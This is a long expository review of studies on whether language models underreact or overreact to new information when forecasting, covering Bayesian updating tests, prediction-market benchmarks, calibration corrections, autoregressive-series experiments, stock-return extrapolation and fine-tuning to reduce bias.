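If the prior and the signal are equally uncertain, the best θ is 1/2, and a forecaster who uses 1/4 underreacts. Neither m nor θ is known for GPT-3.5. Chaudhry suggested estimating m by showing the model irrelevant headlines, such as celebrity gossip, and making it choose "increase" or "decrease". A tester could learn about θ by varying one part of the news at a time and seeing how the answers change.

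### Updates that fall short of Bayes' theorem

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured something closer to θ, without using any outcomes. They studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. For two competing claims, Bayes' theorem requires that

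log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio.

The left-hand side is the observed update, and the right-hand side is the update that the evidence justifies.

One example concerns a speaker's favourite author. The prior odds come from the probabilities the model gives to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is". For the likelihood ratio, the prompt names each author in turn, and the model assigns a probability to the speaker preferring to read "social observers". For the posterior odds, the prompt states that preference first, and the model then assigns probabilities to the two names. If the preference is four times as likely after Austen as after Shakespeare, stating it first should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four.

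Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model across ten topics and calculated the correlation between the observed and justified updates. Larger models were more consistent, with the correlation rising from 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across all the models, this measure of consistency had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

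The larger models may still have updated too little, because a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation. The slope of observed updates on justified ones is the better measure of underreaction, and it was below 1 for every model. It ranged from 0.295 to 0.482 among the ten models whose slopes Imran and colleagues list. With a slope of 0.482, a model that should move from 50% to 70% moves to 60%, the same underreaction as in the opening case.

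The measured slopes may overstate underreaction because the justified update comes from the model's own likelihoods, which may be inaccurate. If a model exaggerates how strongly a reading preference points to Austen, a sensible update will look too small. Noise in the likelihoods would also flatten the slope. If such noise caused all the scatter around the line, the corrected slope would be the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation, or 0.482/0.743² = 0.87 for the Qwen model. With this correction, eight of the ten slopes stay below 1, between 0.74 and 0.93, and only those of the two smallest models rise above it. So noise could explain most of the shortfall in the larger models, but probably not all of it.

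Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-update. The slopes were lower for less probable evidence, so they suspect the cause is related to their evidence sentences being much less likely than the short names they were paired with. They also caution that the probability a model gives to a string of words may not be the belief it would act on, and that none of their models had more than about 15 billion parameters. An assistant that revises an election forecast after reading a news article is doing a rather different task from the one they tested.

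### Holding back from near-certain prices

The Prophet Arena benchmark uses live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model receives the same news sources and current market prices, then gives probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared these probabilities with the prices in a sample of 100 events. The models usually stayed close to the market but gave less extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, rarely went near 100% even when the market was almost certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 moderated their probabilities less, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market when prices were around 50% to 60%, but not when they were high.

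If the prices were right, this is underreaction to very strong evidence. But the models' less confident forecasts may have been justified. We can't tell from this comparison because it includes only markets that resolved to Yes, which makes even good forecasts look too cautious. For example, if the market gives each of a set of events a 95% chance, a model gives each 90%, and 90% of them happen, the model is exactly right. But the comparison leaves out the 10% that didn't happen, so the market looks more accurate.

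The full benchmark of 1,367 events includes both outcomes, and there the models' caution looks better. Yang and colleagues measured the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. All five of the models that they highlight had a smaller gap than the market:

| Forecaster | Average calibration gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
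| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Market price | 0.069 | 0.187 |

The calibration gap has no sign, so it does not show whether the remaining errors came from too much caution or too little. About three-quarters of the events were in sports, and caution may be less justified on other topics. Still, these results make it hard to treat the market price as correct and every departure from it as a mistake.

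Llama 4 Scout had a mean squared error of 0.219, but would have scored 0.187 by copying the market price in its prompt. A forecaster who uses a price efficiently can't do worse than the price on average, so Llama's errors must have been partly predictable from information it had. Excessive caution is a plausible reason, but the model could also have given too much weight to unhelpful news articles.

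A similar sign of inefficiency appears shortly before events resolve. Yang and colleagues found that several leading models were more accurate than the market well in advance, but that the market overtook them in the final hours, which they attribute to markets absorbing breaking news faster. The models had access to the current price, so some of that news had already reached them indirectly, and they seem to have given it too little weight. This is probably the study's best evidence of underreaction, although Yang and colleagues left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results because these depend so heavily on access to real-time information.

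### Pushing probabilities outwards

If a model's probabilities are too close to 50%, moving them away from 50% should make them more accurate. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested this on a forecasting system they built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. In this system, several copies of a language model search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervisor model then tries to resolve their disagreements. According to Alur and colleagues, language models often give about 60% when 85% would be right. Even when an outcome is certain, the models often stop at 95% on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. Changing the prompt helped little.

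The correction they chose is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log odds by a constant d:

log[p̂/(1 − p̂)] = d × log[p/(1 − p)].

Here p is the original probability and p̂ is the corrected one. A d above 1 moves probabilities away from 50% and leaves 50% itself unchanged. Alur and colleagues used d = √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. This turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 90% into 98%.

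On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the system's averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.1110, so the correction took the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, though the difference is not statistically significant. Alur and colleagues took d from earlier work rather than tuning it to these questions. When they instead estimated the correction from a different set of questions, the error fell a little over half as much, to 0.1104.

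The superforecasters' forecasts were also too close to 50%. They improved most with a d of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system. So the AI forecasts needed a larger correction, but most of the problem was not specific to language models.

Some of this underreaction probably comes from averaging. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that triples the odds of an event. Each correctly says 75%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 90%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 75%. The superforecasters' median and the AI system's average both combine several forecasts, so either could be too close to 50% even if no individual forecaster hedged. This effect should be smaller for the AI system because copies of the same model share much of their information, but Alur and colleagues did not separate it from hedging by the individual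 copies.

Hedging also differs from underreacting to news. Hedged forecasts are too close to 50%, whereas forecasts that underreact are too close to the previous forecast. The two errors coincide when the previous forecast was 50%, as in the opening case, but they can also require opposite corrections. Suppose bad news should lower a forecast from 90% to 60%, but the model stops at 75%. Platt scaling with d = √3 raises the 75% to 87%, which undoes most of the revision. The improvement on ForecastBench is therefore good evidence that the system's forecasts were too close to 50%, but only indirect evidence that its models underreact to news.

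### Why models might underreact

Alur and colleagues think hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. This is plausible, since people may well prefer an assistant that admits uncertainty, but Alur and colleagues did not compare models before and after this training. Imran and colleagues tested base models, which had not had this training, and found that they still updated too little. Unless that result is just a measurement problem, caution learned from human feedback can't be the whole explanation.

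Models may also give too much weight to what they learned in training. In Chaudhry's formula, θ would then be too low. A model whose training data mostly described 2% inflation might keep forecasting close to 2% after reading that inflation had reached 4%. This differs from hedging because old knowledge can pull a probability towards 5% or 95% as easily as towards 50%.

Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction markets in August 2025 and found some evidence of how misleading old knowledge can be. On the 64 markets that had closed by late that month, the system had a mean squared error of 0.3609 without a search tool and 0.1002 with one. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so without search the system was often confidently wrong. With search it slightly outperformed the market, which suggests that recent news can largely override what a model remembers. The experiment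 compared separate runs and didn't track how one forecast changed, so it doesn't show whether the system moved far enough on each piece of news.

Bybee argues that models learn human mistakes from human writing. A newspaper column on why a supply shortage will raise prices relies on a theory of how the economy works. In Bybee's view, a model trained on enough such text will apply the same theories to new headlines, whether or not they are accurate. In a talk for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Bybee used GPT-3.5's written explanations to identify one such mistake. The model treated good news about companies' cash flows as a reason for share prices to rise in future, although prices should already reflect that news. This mistake helps explain the model's poor forecasts of stock returns, but not slow reactions to news about inflation or output.

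Human writing may not teach a model to underreact. The professionals' average forecast underreacts, but individuals may not. The people in Augenblick and Rabin's data tended to shift their estimates too much. Qwen3-32B, which also learned from large amounts of human text, tended to do the same in Gao and colleagues' tests.

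## The case that models overreact and extrapolate

Most of the evidence for overreaction comes from tests in which models forecast the next number in a series. If testers generate the series from a formula, they know the best possible forecast and don't have to judge how much a headline should have changed it. Several models have given too much weight to the latest number, both on these series and on stock returns. The most detailed results are for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and Qwen3-32B, released in 2025.

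### The original experiment on people

The main test began as an experiment on people by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*. It used first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous value plus a random shock:

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + εₜ₊₁.

The fraction ρ is the series' persistence. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the rational forecast is 0.6 × 50 = 30 for the next value and 0.6 × 30 = 18 for the one after. The rational forecast is always 0 when ρ is 0, because the series is pure noise, and is the latest value when ρ is 1, because the series is a random walk.

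An earlier version, *Overreaction and Working Memory* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), describes the main experiment, which had 207 online participants. Each person saw a graph of 40 past values of one series, which had a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. They forecast the next two values, then saw the first of them, and repeated this for 40 rounds, earning more for accurate forecasts. They therefore forecast nearly every value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead, and the revision is the difference between the two forecasts.

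The error-on-revision slopes were negative, and more negative for less persistent series. Afrouzi and colleagues prefer a more direct measure, the slope from regressing forecasts on the latest value, which is the persistence people seem to believe in. This slope was about 1 for random walks, which is correct, but about 0.45 for pure noise, where the correct slope is 0. According to the paper's Internet Appendix, it was 0.85 when the true persistence was 0.6, so after a value of 50, people's forecasts were about 12 points too high.

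Knowing the type of process that generated a series didn't reduce overreaction. In a separate experiment on 204 MIT students, Afrouzi and colleagues told about half of them that the series was first-order autoregressive, without revealing its persistence, ρ. When the true persistence was 0.2, these students' forecasts implied a persistence of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

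### The same test on Qwen3-32B

In 2026, Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a text version of this task that listed the past 40 values and asked for forecasts of the next two. The slope was negative at all six levels of persistence, ranging from −0.456 (t = −19.05) at a persistence of 0 to −0.260 (t = −10.37) at a persistence of 1.

Suppose the model is given a new value and raises its forecast of the next one by 20 points. With a slope of −0.456, the outcome will be about 9 points below the new forecast on average, so raising the forecast by only about 11 points would have been more accurate. With a slope of −0.260, the outcome will be about 5 points below the new forecast on average.

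The slope is a better guide to the direction of the mistake than to its size. Suppose a forecaster facing pure noise always predicts a fraction k of the latest value, both one and two steps ahead. The revision is k(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) and the error is xₜ₊₁ − kxₜ, so the slope is

b = −k²Var(x) / [2k²Var(x)] = −1/2,

whatever k is. With k = 0.01 the forecasts are almost perfect, and with k = 1 their expected squared error is twice the minimum, but the regression gives the same answer. Afrouzi and colleagues make the general point that this slope does not directly measure the degree of overreaction.

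Qwen3-32B made a large mistake on pure noise. Its one-step forecasts should not have varied at all, but they had a standard deviation of 18.9, nearly as high as the series' own 20. This implies an expected squared error of about 757, compared with 400 for a constant forecast of 0.

The prompt may have contributed to the overreaction. Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the latest value, to imitate how people start from the last point on a graph. A model that answers "no change" repeats the latest value, which is correct for a random walk but a severe overreaction if the series is pure noise. A forecaster who always did this would have slopes of −(1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the persistence of the series, so the slope would go from −0.5 at a persistence of 0 to zero at 1. Models could therefore show the human-like pattern of overreacting more to less persistent series just by repeating the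 latest value.

Repeating the latest value can't explain Qwen3-32B's slope of −0.260 on random walks. The model may have extrapolated the latest rise or fall, although noise in the forecasts can also make the slope negative. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), however, reports nearly rational one-step forecasts from three larger models.

### Extrapolating stock returns

Extrapolation means expecting recent trends to continue. To test for it in stock forecasts, Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B twelve monthly returns for a company in the S&P 500 and asked for the next one. They left out names and dates so the model could not easily recall the actual return. They then regressed 51,724 forecasts from 2016 to 2024 on the past returns, adjusting for company and month averages.

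The coefficient, or loading, on the latest month's return was 0.394. If one stock had returned ten percentage points more than another last month, the model forecast about 3.9 points more for it next month. The same regression on actual returns had a loading of −0.048, so the stock with the higher return last month actually returned about 0.5 points less. The loading of the forecast error was therefore −0.048 − 0.394 = −0.442, a predictable error of about 4.4 points for every ten-point difference in last month's return.

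*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour in GPT-4o. The study used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected returns over the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks based on twelve weeks of returns, again without seeing their names.

Both people and GPT-4o favoured recent winners, but GPT-4o did so about three times as strongly. A stock that had returned five percentage points more in the latest week ranked about 1.9 places higher in GPT-4o's list and 0.6 places higher in people's. Past rankings explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's forecasts, and nearly all of that came from the latest week's ranking. The latest week's return had no significant relationship with later returns, and returns from two to four weeks before the forecast tended to reverse.

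However, a ranking is a rather weak test of overreaction. If the returns contain almost no useful information, the rational forecast is nearly the same for all ten stocks, but GPT-4o still has to put them in some order. Last week's order is about as good as any other. GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to later returns, but the relationship was mostly not statistically significant. Still, GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 0.73 in its rankings, which is hard to reconcile with an arbitrary choice. Qwen3-32B's numerical forecasts are stronger evidence of overreaction, because the model could have forecast the same modest return for every stock.

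Chen and colleagues also checked several other explanations:

- Memory of past prices is an unlikely cause, because the loading on the latest week was 25.6 in simulated contests after GPT-4o's training data ended and 23.3 in similar contests before.
- Relabelling the returns as changes in companies' cash flows made almost no difference, so the habit is not specific to share prices.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o when asked whether the whole market would rise or fall over six months.

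The most revealing check used simulated market returns, with the correlation between one month's return and the next ranging from −0.9 to 0.9. At 0.9, an extra point of return this month should add about 4.2 points over the next six months. At −0.9, it should subtract about 0.2. The weight GPT-4o's forecasts put on the latest month barely changed, from 6.6 to 5.9. A series that flips direction nearly every month should be easy to recognise even from twelve months of data, which are too few to estimate a moderate correlation well.

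Both groups of researchers suggest that models extrapolate because they are trained on human writing about markets. The cash-flow result and the artificial series suggest a broader habit. A general tendency to continue number patterns seems at least as plausible an explanation, although neither study traced the behaviour to particular training data.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a range of possible returns. They chose 500 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023, and supplied up to ten years of earlier monthly returns for each. GPT-4o gave an expected return, a low value that the actual return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. About 80% of actual returns should have fallen between the low and high values.

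GPT-4o's ranges contained only 69.3% of outcomes. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the returns in the prompt would have contained 78.0%, so GPT-4o would have done better by using those percentiles. Most of the misses were above the range, with 19.3% of outcomes exceeding the high value. GPT-4o's ranges were still much better than those of chief financial officers forecasting the stock market in an earlier survey, whose 80% ranges contained only 36% of outcomes.

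GPT-4o's forecasts were also optimistic, averaging 2.0% a month, while the histories it was given averaged 1.38% and the actual returns averaged 1.12%. The gap between forecasts and actual returns could be due to chance (p = 0.11), because monthly stock returns are noisy.

Ranges that are too narrow and forecasts that are too high are predictable errors, but they are not overreaction, because a model could make either error while responding perfectly to the latest return.

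### Telling the model not to extrapolate

When asked, GPT-4o can list extrapolation among investors' common mistakes and summarise the evidence that short-term returns reverse. This knowledge did little to improve its forecasts. In the market test, the loading on the latest month was 9.17 with the ordinary prompt, 9.06 when Chen and colleagues told the model to think step by step, and 9.65 when they told it to avoid human biases. It fell to 6.21 with their best prompt, which explained that investors extrapolate and that such expectations predict returns badly. No prompt fixed the narrow ranges either. With the best of the four prompts, the ranges contained 71.9% of outcomes.

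Gao and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-32B. Calling the model "a sophisticated rational investor" slightly increased its extrapolation of stock returns, from 0.394 to 0.430. Defining extrapolation bias and telling the model to avoid it reduced the extrapolation to 0.234, but the forecasts were still negatively related to actual returns.

Good prompts can therefore help, but the tester has to know which mistake to warn about. A warning against extrapolation could also make forecasts worse when a trend is likely to continue.

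### Training the model on rational forecasts

Since prompts had not removed the bias, Gao and colleagues changed the model itself. For the artificial series, they:

1. Generated 128 new series at each level of persistence, which gave about 30,000 forecasting problems.
2. Paired each problem with the rational forecast. For a persistence of 0.6 and a latest value of 50, the right answer for the next value is 30, whatever value actually came next. This keeps the luck of individual outcomes out of the training answers.
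3. Trained the model to give these answers using low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them.
4. Monitored performance on separate validation series and stopped when it no longer improved.
5. Tested the result on the same series they had used to test the untrained model, which they had kept out of training.

Low-rank adaptation replaces a matrix W, one of the large tables of numbers inside a model, with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain only 160,000. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. Training then adjusts only B and A, which makes it cheap and less likely to damage the model's other abilities. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

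The slopes moved close to zero, and none was statistically significant:

| Persistence | Slope, original model | Slope, with warning | Slope, after training | Forecast spread, rational | Forecast spread, original | Forecast spread, after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
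| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 | – | 164.3 | 157.1 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the one-step forecasts. For rational forecasts of a long series, it is 20ρ/√(1 − ρ²), except for a random walk, where it has no fixed value.

### What the training taught

The trained model had to estimate how persistent each series was from 40 values alone, and it seems to have done this well. Its forecasts varied about as much as the series themselves before training, but by nearly the right amount at each level of persistence afterwards.

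But the test series came from the same family as the training series, with the same six levels of persistence, average of zero and size of shocks. The results show that the model learned to forecast this family, but it may not forecast other series rationally. A harder test would use negative persistence, a different average or a seasonal pattern. An even better test would check whether the model trained on artificial series also stopped extrapolating stock returns, but Gao and colleagues trained separately on stock data.

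Even within the family, the two-step forecasts were still poor. On pure noise they should always have been 0, but after training they averaged 6.0, with a standard deviation of 12.1. The later one-step forecasts of the same values averaged 0.2. The model therefore lowered its forecast by 5.9 on average when the target came one step closer, compared with 3.0 before training. This violates the martingale property because the direction of the average revision was predictable. The error-on-revision regression did not detect the problem because it uses only the errors of the one-step forecasts, which were nearly right.

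For stocks, nobody knows the rational forecast, so Gao and colleagues trained the model on the returns that followed. They used data from 2001 to 2011 for training and 2012 to 2015 for validation, then tested the model on 2016 to 2024. The loading on the latest month's return fell from 0.394 to −0.120, meaning the model now forecast lower returns for recent winners than for other stocks.

The change of sign is an improvement, because returns did tend to reverse slightly. But the model overshot, with a loading two and a half times the actual −0.048. For a stock that had returned ten points more than another the previous month, the predictable error went from −4.4 points to about +0.7. One plausible reason is that reversals were stronger in the training period, 2001 to 2011, and the model applied that pattern to a market that had changed.

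Other checks also suggest the new forecasts were far from efficient. In a regression of actual returns on forecasts, where an efficient forecaster would have a slope of 1, the slope rose from −0.074 to only 0.136. The average forecast also got worse after training, rising from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%, or about 41% a year. Training greatly reduced the extrapolation but introduced a large optimistic bias.

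## Why the same tests give opposite signs

Imran and colleagues found that every base model they tested updated too little, while Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B overreacted at every level of persistence. Both could be right, since some studies suggest that the direction of any error depends on the task, the horizon and the model, and that capable models are close to efficient on certain tasks.

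### Rational at one step, biased at five

The best evidence for this view comes from *Behavioral Economics of AI*, in which Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin gave Afrouzi and colleagues' forecasting task to six models that could read charts. The models made five rounds of forecasts for each of 600 artificial series, with their earlier answers still in the conversation.

Like Afrouzi and colleagues, Bini and colleagues regressed the forecasts on the latest value:

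Fₜxₜ₊ₕ = c + ρ̂ʰxₜ + u.

Here h is the number of steps ahead and ρ̂ is the perceived persistence, which should equal the true persistence ρ. The testers chose ρ themselves, so they don't need outcomes to run the test.

In forecasts one step ahead, the perceived persistence of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true persistence at every level. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, like people, overestimated persistence, especially when it was low. Bini and colleagues describe this as a difference between large and small models. GPT-4o doesn't clearly fit the small group, because its size isn't public and it scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on the general-knowledge test they list.

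In forecasts five steps ahead, the three large models also had the human-like bias. But perceived persistence, ρ̂, exaggerates small mistakes at long horizons, because calculating it here means taking a fifth root. If ρ is 0.2, the rational weight on the latest value is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. A model that used a weight of 0.01 instead would raise its forecast by only 0.2 points after a value of 20, but its ρ̂ would be 0.40, twice the true figure. If ρ is 0.8, adding 0.01 to the rational weight would raise ρ̂ only to 0.805. A chart of the weights would show the size of the long-horizon errors more fairly.

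Telling the large models that the series was first-order autoregressive made their one-step forecasts worse. The same hint had made no significant difference to people's forecasts.

The one-step results are hard to square with Qwen3-32B's overreaction, but the two experiments differed in almost every detail. Qwen3-32B read lists of numbers instead of charts, forecast changes instead of levels, and went through forty rounds instead of five. The tests differed too. Suppose a model responds correctly to a random walk on average, but each of its forecasts also has random scatter with a standard deviation of 15. Its perceived persistence is exactly 1, so it looks rational. With shocks of 20, its error-on-revision slope is

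b = −15² / (20² + 15² + 15²) = −0.26,

which is the slope that Gao and colleagues found for Qwen3-32B on random walks. This doesn't show that scatter was the cause, but the two tests can disagree about the same forecasts.

Bini and colleagues also asked the models ten questions from psychology experiments on mistaken beliefs, such as neglecting sample size. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, Llama 3 70B to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Many of these questions are famous, so the models may have learned the answers in training.

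### Price forecasts in an experimental market

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts in a market where traders could buy and sell one asset for 30 rounds. Each round, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5% interest. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end, so a share was always worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. In each model market, 20 copies of a single model traded with each other, and 342 people traded in 19 separate markets. In every round, each trader forecast the price in that round and two, five and ten rounds later.

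| Traders | Average error, current round | Average error, ten rounds ahead | Standard deviation of errors, ten rounds ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.09 | −0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.14 | −1.23 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4o | +0.04 | −2.05 | 1.68 |
| Mistral Large | 0.00 | −2.38 | 2.96 |
| Grok-2 | −0.31 | 0.00 | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.54 | −8.64 | 2.68 |
| People | +1.67 | −0.53 | 25.44 |

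Henning and colleagues then ran three tests on each trader separately and counted how many passed:

- **Average error.** No GPT-3.5 trader passed at any horizon. GPT-4o did best for the current round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the most similar to people, and fewer of their traders passed as the horizon grew.
- **Serial correlation of current-round errors.** GPT-3.5 had the highest share of passes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 had the lowest.
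- **Errors regressed on forecasts.** Gemini 1.5 Pro did well at all four horizons, while most GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o traders failed.

The paper gives the shares only as charts, apart from GPT-3.5's zero, but the rankings still show how much the verdict depends on the test. GPT-4o came first on one test and near the bottom on another. GPT-3.5 could pass the serial correlation test because a forecaster that is always about 1.5 too high makes errors that don't depend on the previous one.

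The share of passes is a poor way to compare the models with people, because noisy forecasters pass more easily. The experiment could check 20 of each trader's forecasts made ten rounds ahead. With the standard deviations above, a simple t-test would fail GPT-4o for an average error of about 0.8, but a person only for an average error of about 12. People also had a harder task, since the average price in their markets was 31, compared with 13 to 18 in the models' markets. Long-range forecasts also cover overlapping periods, which makes a simple t-test fail forecasters too often and could explain part of the decline in passes at longer horizons.

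Another problem is that traders earned a bonus for any forecast within 2.5 units of the price, so they did best to forecast the middle of the most likely range, even if the average price was different. If the price usually stayed near 14 but occasionally rose to 30, a sensible trader would forecast about 14 and be too low on average.

### Newer models on other tasks

All the models in these two experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a replication of either experiment on the leading models of 2026. Some newer results come from other tasks.

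*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that forecasts by GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 were typically 0.37 to 0.44 times the size of the outcomes, and treats this as too conservative. But rational forecasts vary less than outcomes, as Muth explained, so smaller forecasts aren't necessarily a sign of underreaction. If the available information can explain a share R² of the variation in returns, the standard deviation of the forecasts should be √R² times that of the outcomes, which is 0.1 times for an R² of 1%. A ratio of 0.4 would be about right only if R² were 16%, which would be remarkably high for share prices, so the forecasts may have been too large.

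The three models also predicted gains on about 70% of tasks, although prices rose on only 51%. This gap is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks, because if every stock had a 51% chance of rising, the best guess at the direction would be a gain every time.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had average calibration gaps of 0.033 and 0.022 on multiple-choice questions about science, while every other model had a gap of at least 0.2. Yet all the models overestimated how long scientific advances would take. Some of this error is to be expected if the questions covered only advances that had already happened, because slower advances would be missing.

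### News in words or in numbers

Much of the evidence for underreaction comes from tests that give models text, and much of the evidence for overreaction comes from tests that give them columns of numbers. Perhaps models treat a sentence as one more opinion but a number as a fact. The results of Imran and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues fit this explanation. Akke and colleagues, who provide some further support, had models choose a series of biochemical experiments and used another model to infer their beliefs from their written reasoning. Every model overreacted to new measurements on every dataset, and gave too little weight to its prior knowledge of the chemistry.

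But models can overreact to words too. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes models that answered forecasting questions correctly without news and wrongly with it. After reading headlines that called a rise in tariffs to 150% "likely", one model switched to a 65% forecast that tariffs would reach a certain level. These are selected failures, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

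*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) compared words and numbers more directly. Khaybullina wrote artificial earnings announcements and independently reversed the recent share price trend, the tone of some commentary, and whether earnings had beaten expectations. Khaybullina told six small chat models that the commentary was opinion and contained no new facts, so a rational reader would have ignored it. The models then chose between a positive and a negative market reaction.

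Reversing the tone had a larger average effect than reversing the earnings surprise in five of the six models. In Phi-3.5-mini, cheerful commentary raised the relative probability of the positive answer by 45 percentage points, compared with 7 points for good earnings. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, where good earnings raised it by 87 points and cheerful commentary by 10. The four smallest models barely responded to the earnings, but they were also only 51% to 64% accurate when asked directly whether the company had beaten expectations, so their problem was at least as much with arithmetic as with belief updating.

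These results are the reverse of what the explanation predicts, since most of the models gave worthless words too much weight. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) similarly found in 1.68 million news events that share prices underreacted to hard figures and overreacted to stories. If models learned their habits from people, text should make them overreact too. However, Khaybullina had no outcomes or correct probabilities to compare the answers with. She also didn't compare responses to the same fact given in words and in numbers, because the tone and the earnings were different pieces of information.

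### How long the news matters

A forecaster who responds the same way to all news will overreact when its effects are temporary and underreact when they are permanent. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found both mistakes in the same chat models when they repeated an experiment first run on people. The models forecast a series that had temporary noise and whose level could shift permanently. The best method is to correct each forecast by a fixed fraction of the latest error. This fraction is 0 when the level never shifts and 0.94 when large permanent shifts are common. Like people, the models corrected too much in the stable series and too little in the unstable one.

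This shows that the sign can change even when all the news is numerical. But the benchmarks leave little room for any other result, because a model can't underreact when the correct response is zero and can overreact only slightly when it is 0.94. A model that always moved halfway would overreact in the first case and underreact in the second, and so would one that picked a fraction at random.

The explanation is still attractive because it could reconcile much of the evidence. Real news about an election should change the forecast until more news arrives, whereas last month's return on a stock barely helps predict next month's. A model that always moved its forecast halfway would underreact to the election news and overreact to the stock return.

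However, Qwen3-32B overreacted even to random walks, where every shock is permanent. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to the latest month in Chen and colleagues' simulated markets when returns were very persistent. A better test would vary how long the event lasts in otherwise similar news stories, for example by having a factory close for a week or permanently.

### The forecast horizon

The five-step forecasts in Bini and colleagues' experiment suggest that models overreact more as the target gets further away. In the experimental market, average errors also tended to grow with the horizon, except Grok-2's. But the models on Prophet Arena seemed to give too little weight to market prices in the final hours before events resolved. Together, these results could mean that models underreact at short horizons and overreact at long ones.

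The forecast horizon may affect the size of the error, but it can't explain the sign on its own. Qwen3-32B overreacted when forecasting the next value, and GPT-4o extrapolated returns when ranking stocks for the following week.

A tester can also confuse the horizon with the length of the conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates became smaller and less consistent with Bayes' theorem as games went on. A model that forecasts an election every week in one long conversation could start to underreact because the conversation is long, even as the election gets closer. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to ask for forecasts at several horizons in fresh conversations, with the same news in each.

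### The size of the news

Larsen-Hallock and colleagues found both signs in sales forecasts, apparently because analysts used one rule for all news even though extreme surprises are usually temporary.

Suppose that, on average, 40% of an ordinary surprise carries into next year's growth but only 10% of an extreme one does, and that analysts always assume 30%. After a surprise of 5 percentage points, they raise their forecast by 1.5 points when they should raise it by 2, so the average error is +0.5. After a surprise of 50 points, they raise it by 15 when they should raise it by 5, so the average error is −10. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues found the pattern in American and foreign companies and in most industries. However, they used averages of several analysts' forecasts, and averaging may account for some of the underreaction.

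Language models might do the same, but this can't explain Qwen3-32B's results on the artificial series. The shocks in those series came from a normal distribution, so the best proportional response was the same for large and small shocks. Nobody seems to have sorted a language model's revisions by size and plotted the average errors, although Gao and colleagues' forecasts would be enough to do this.

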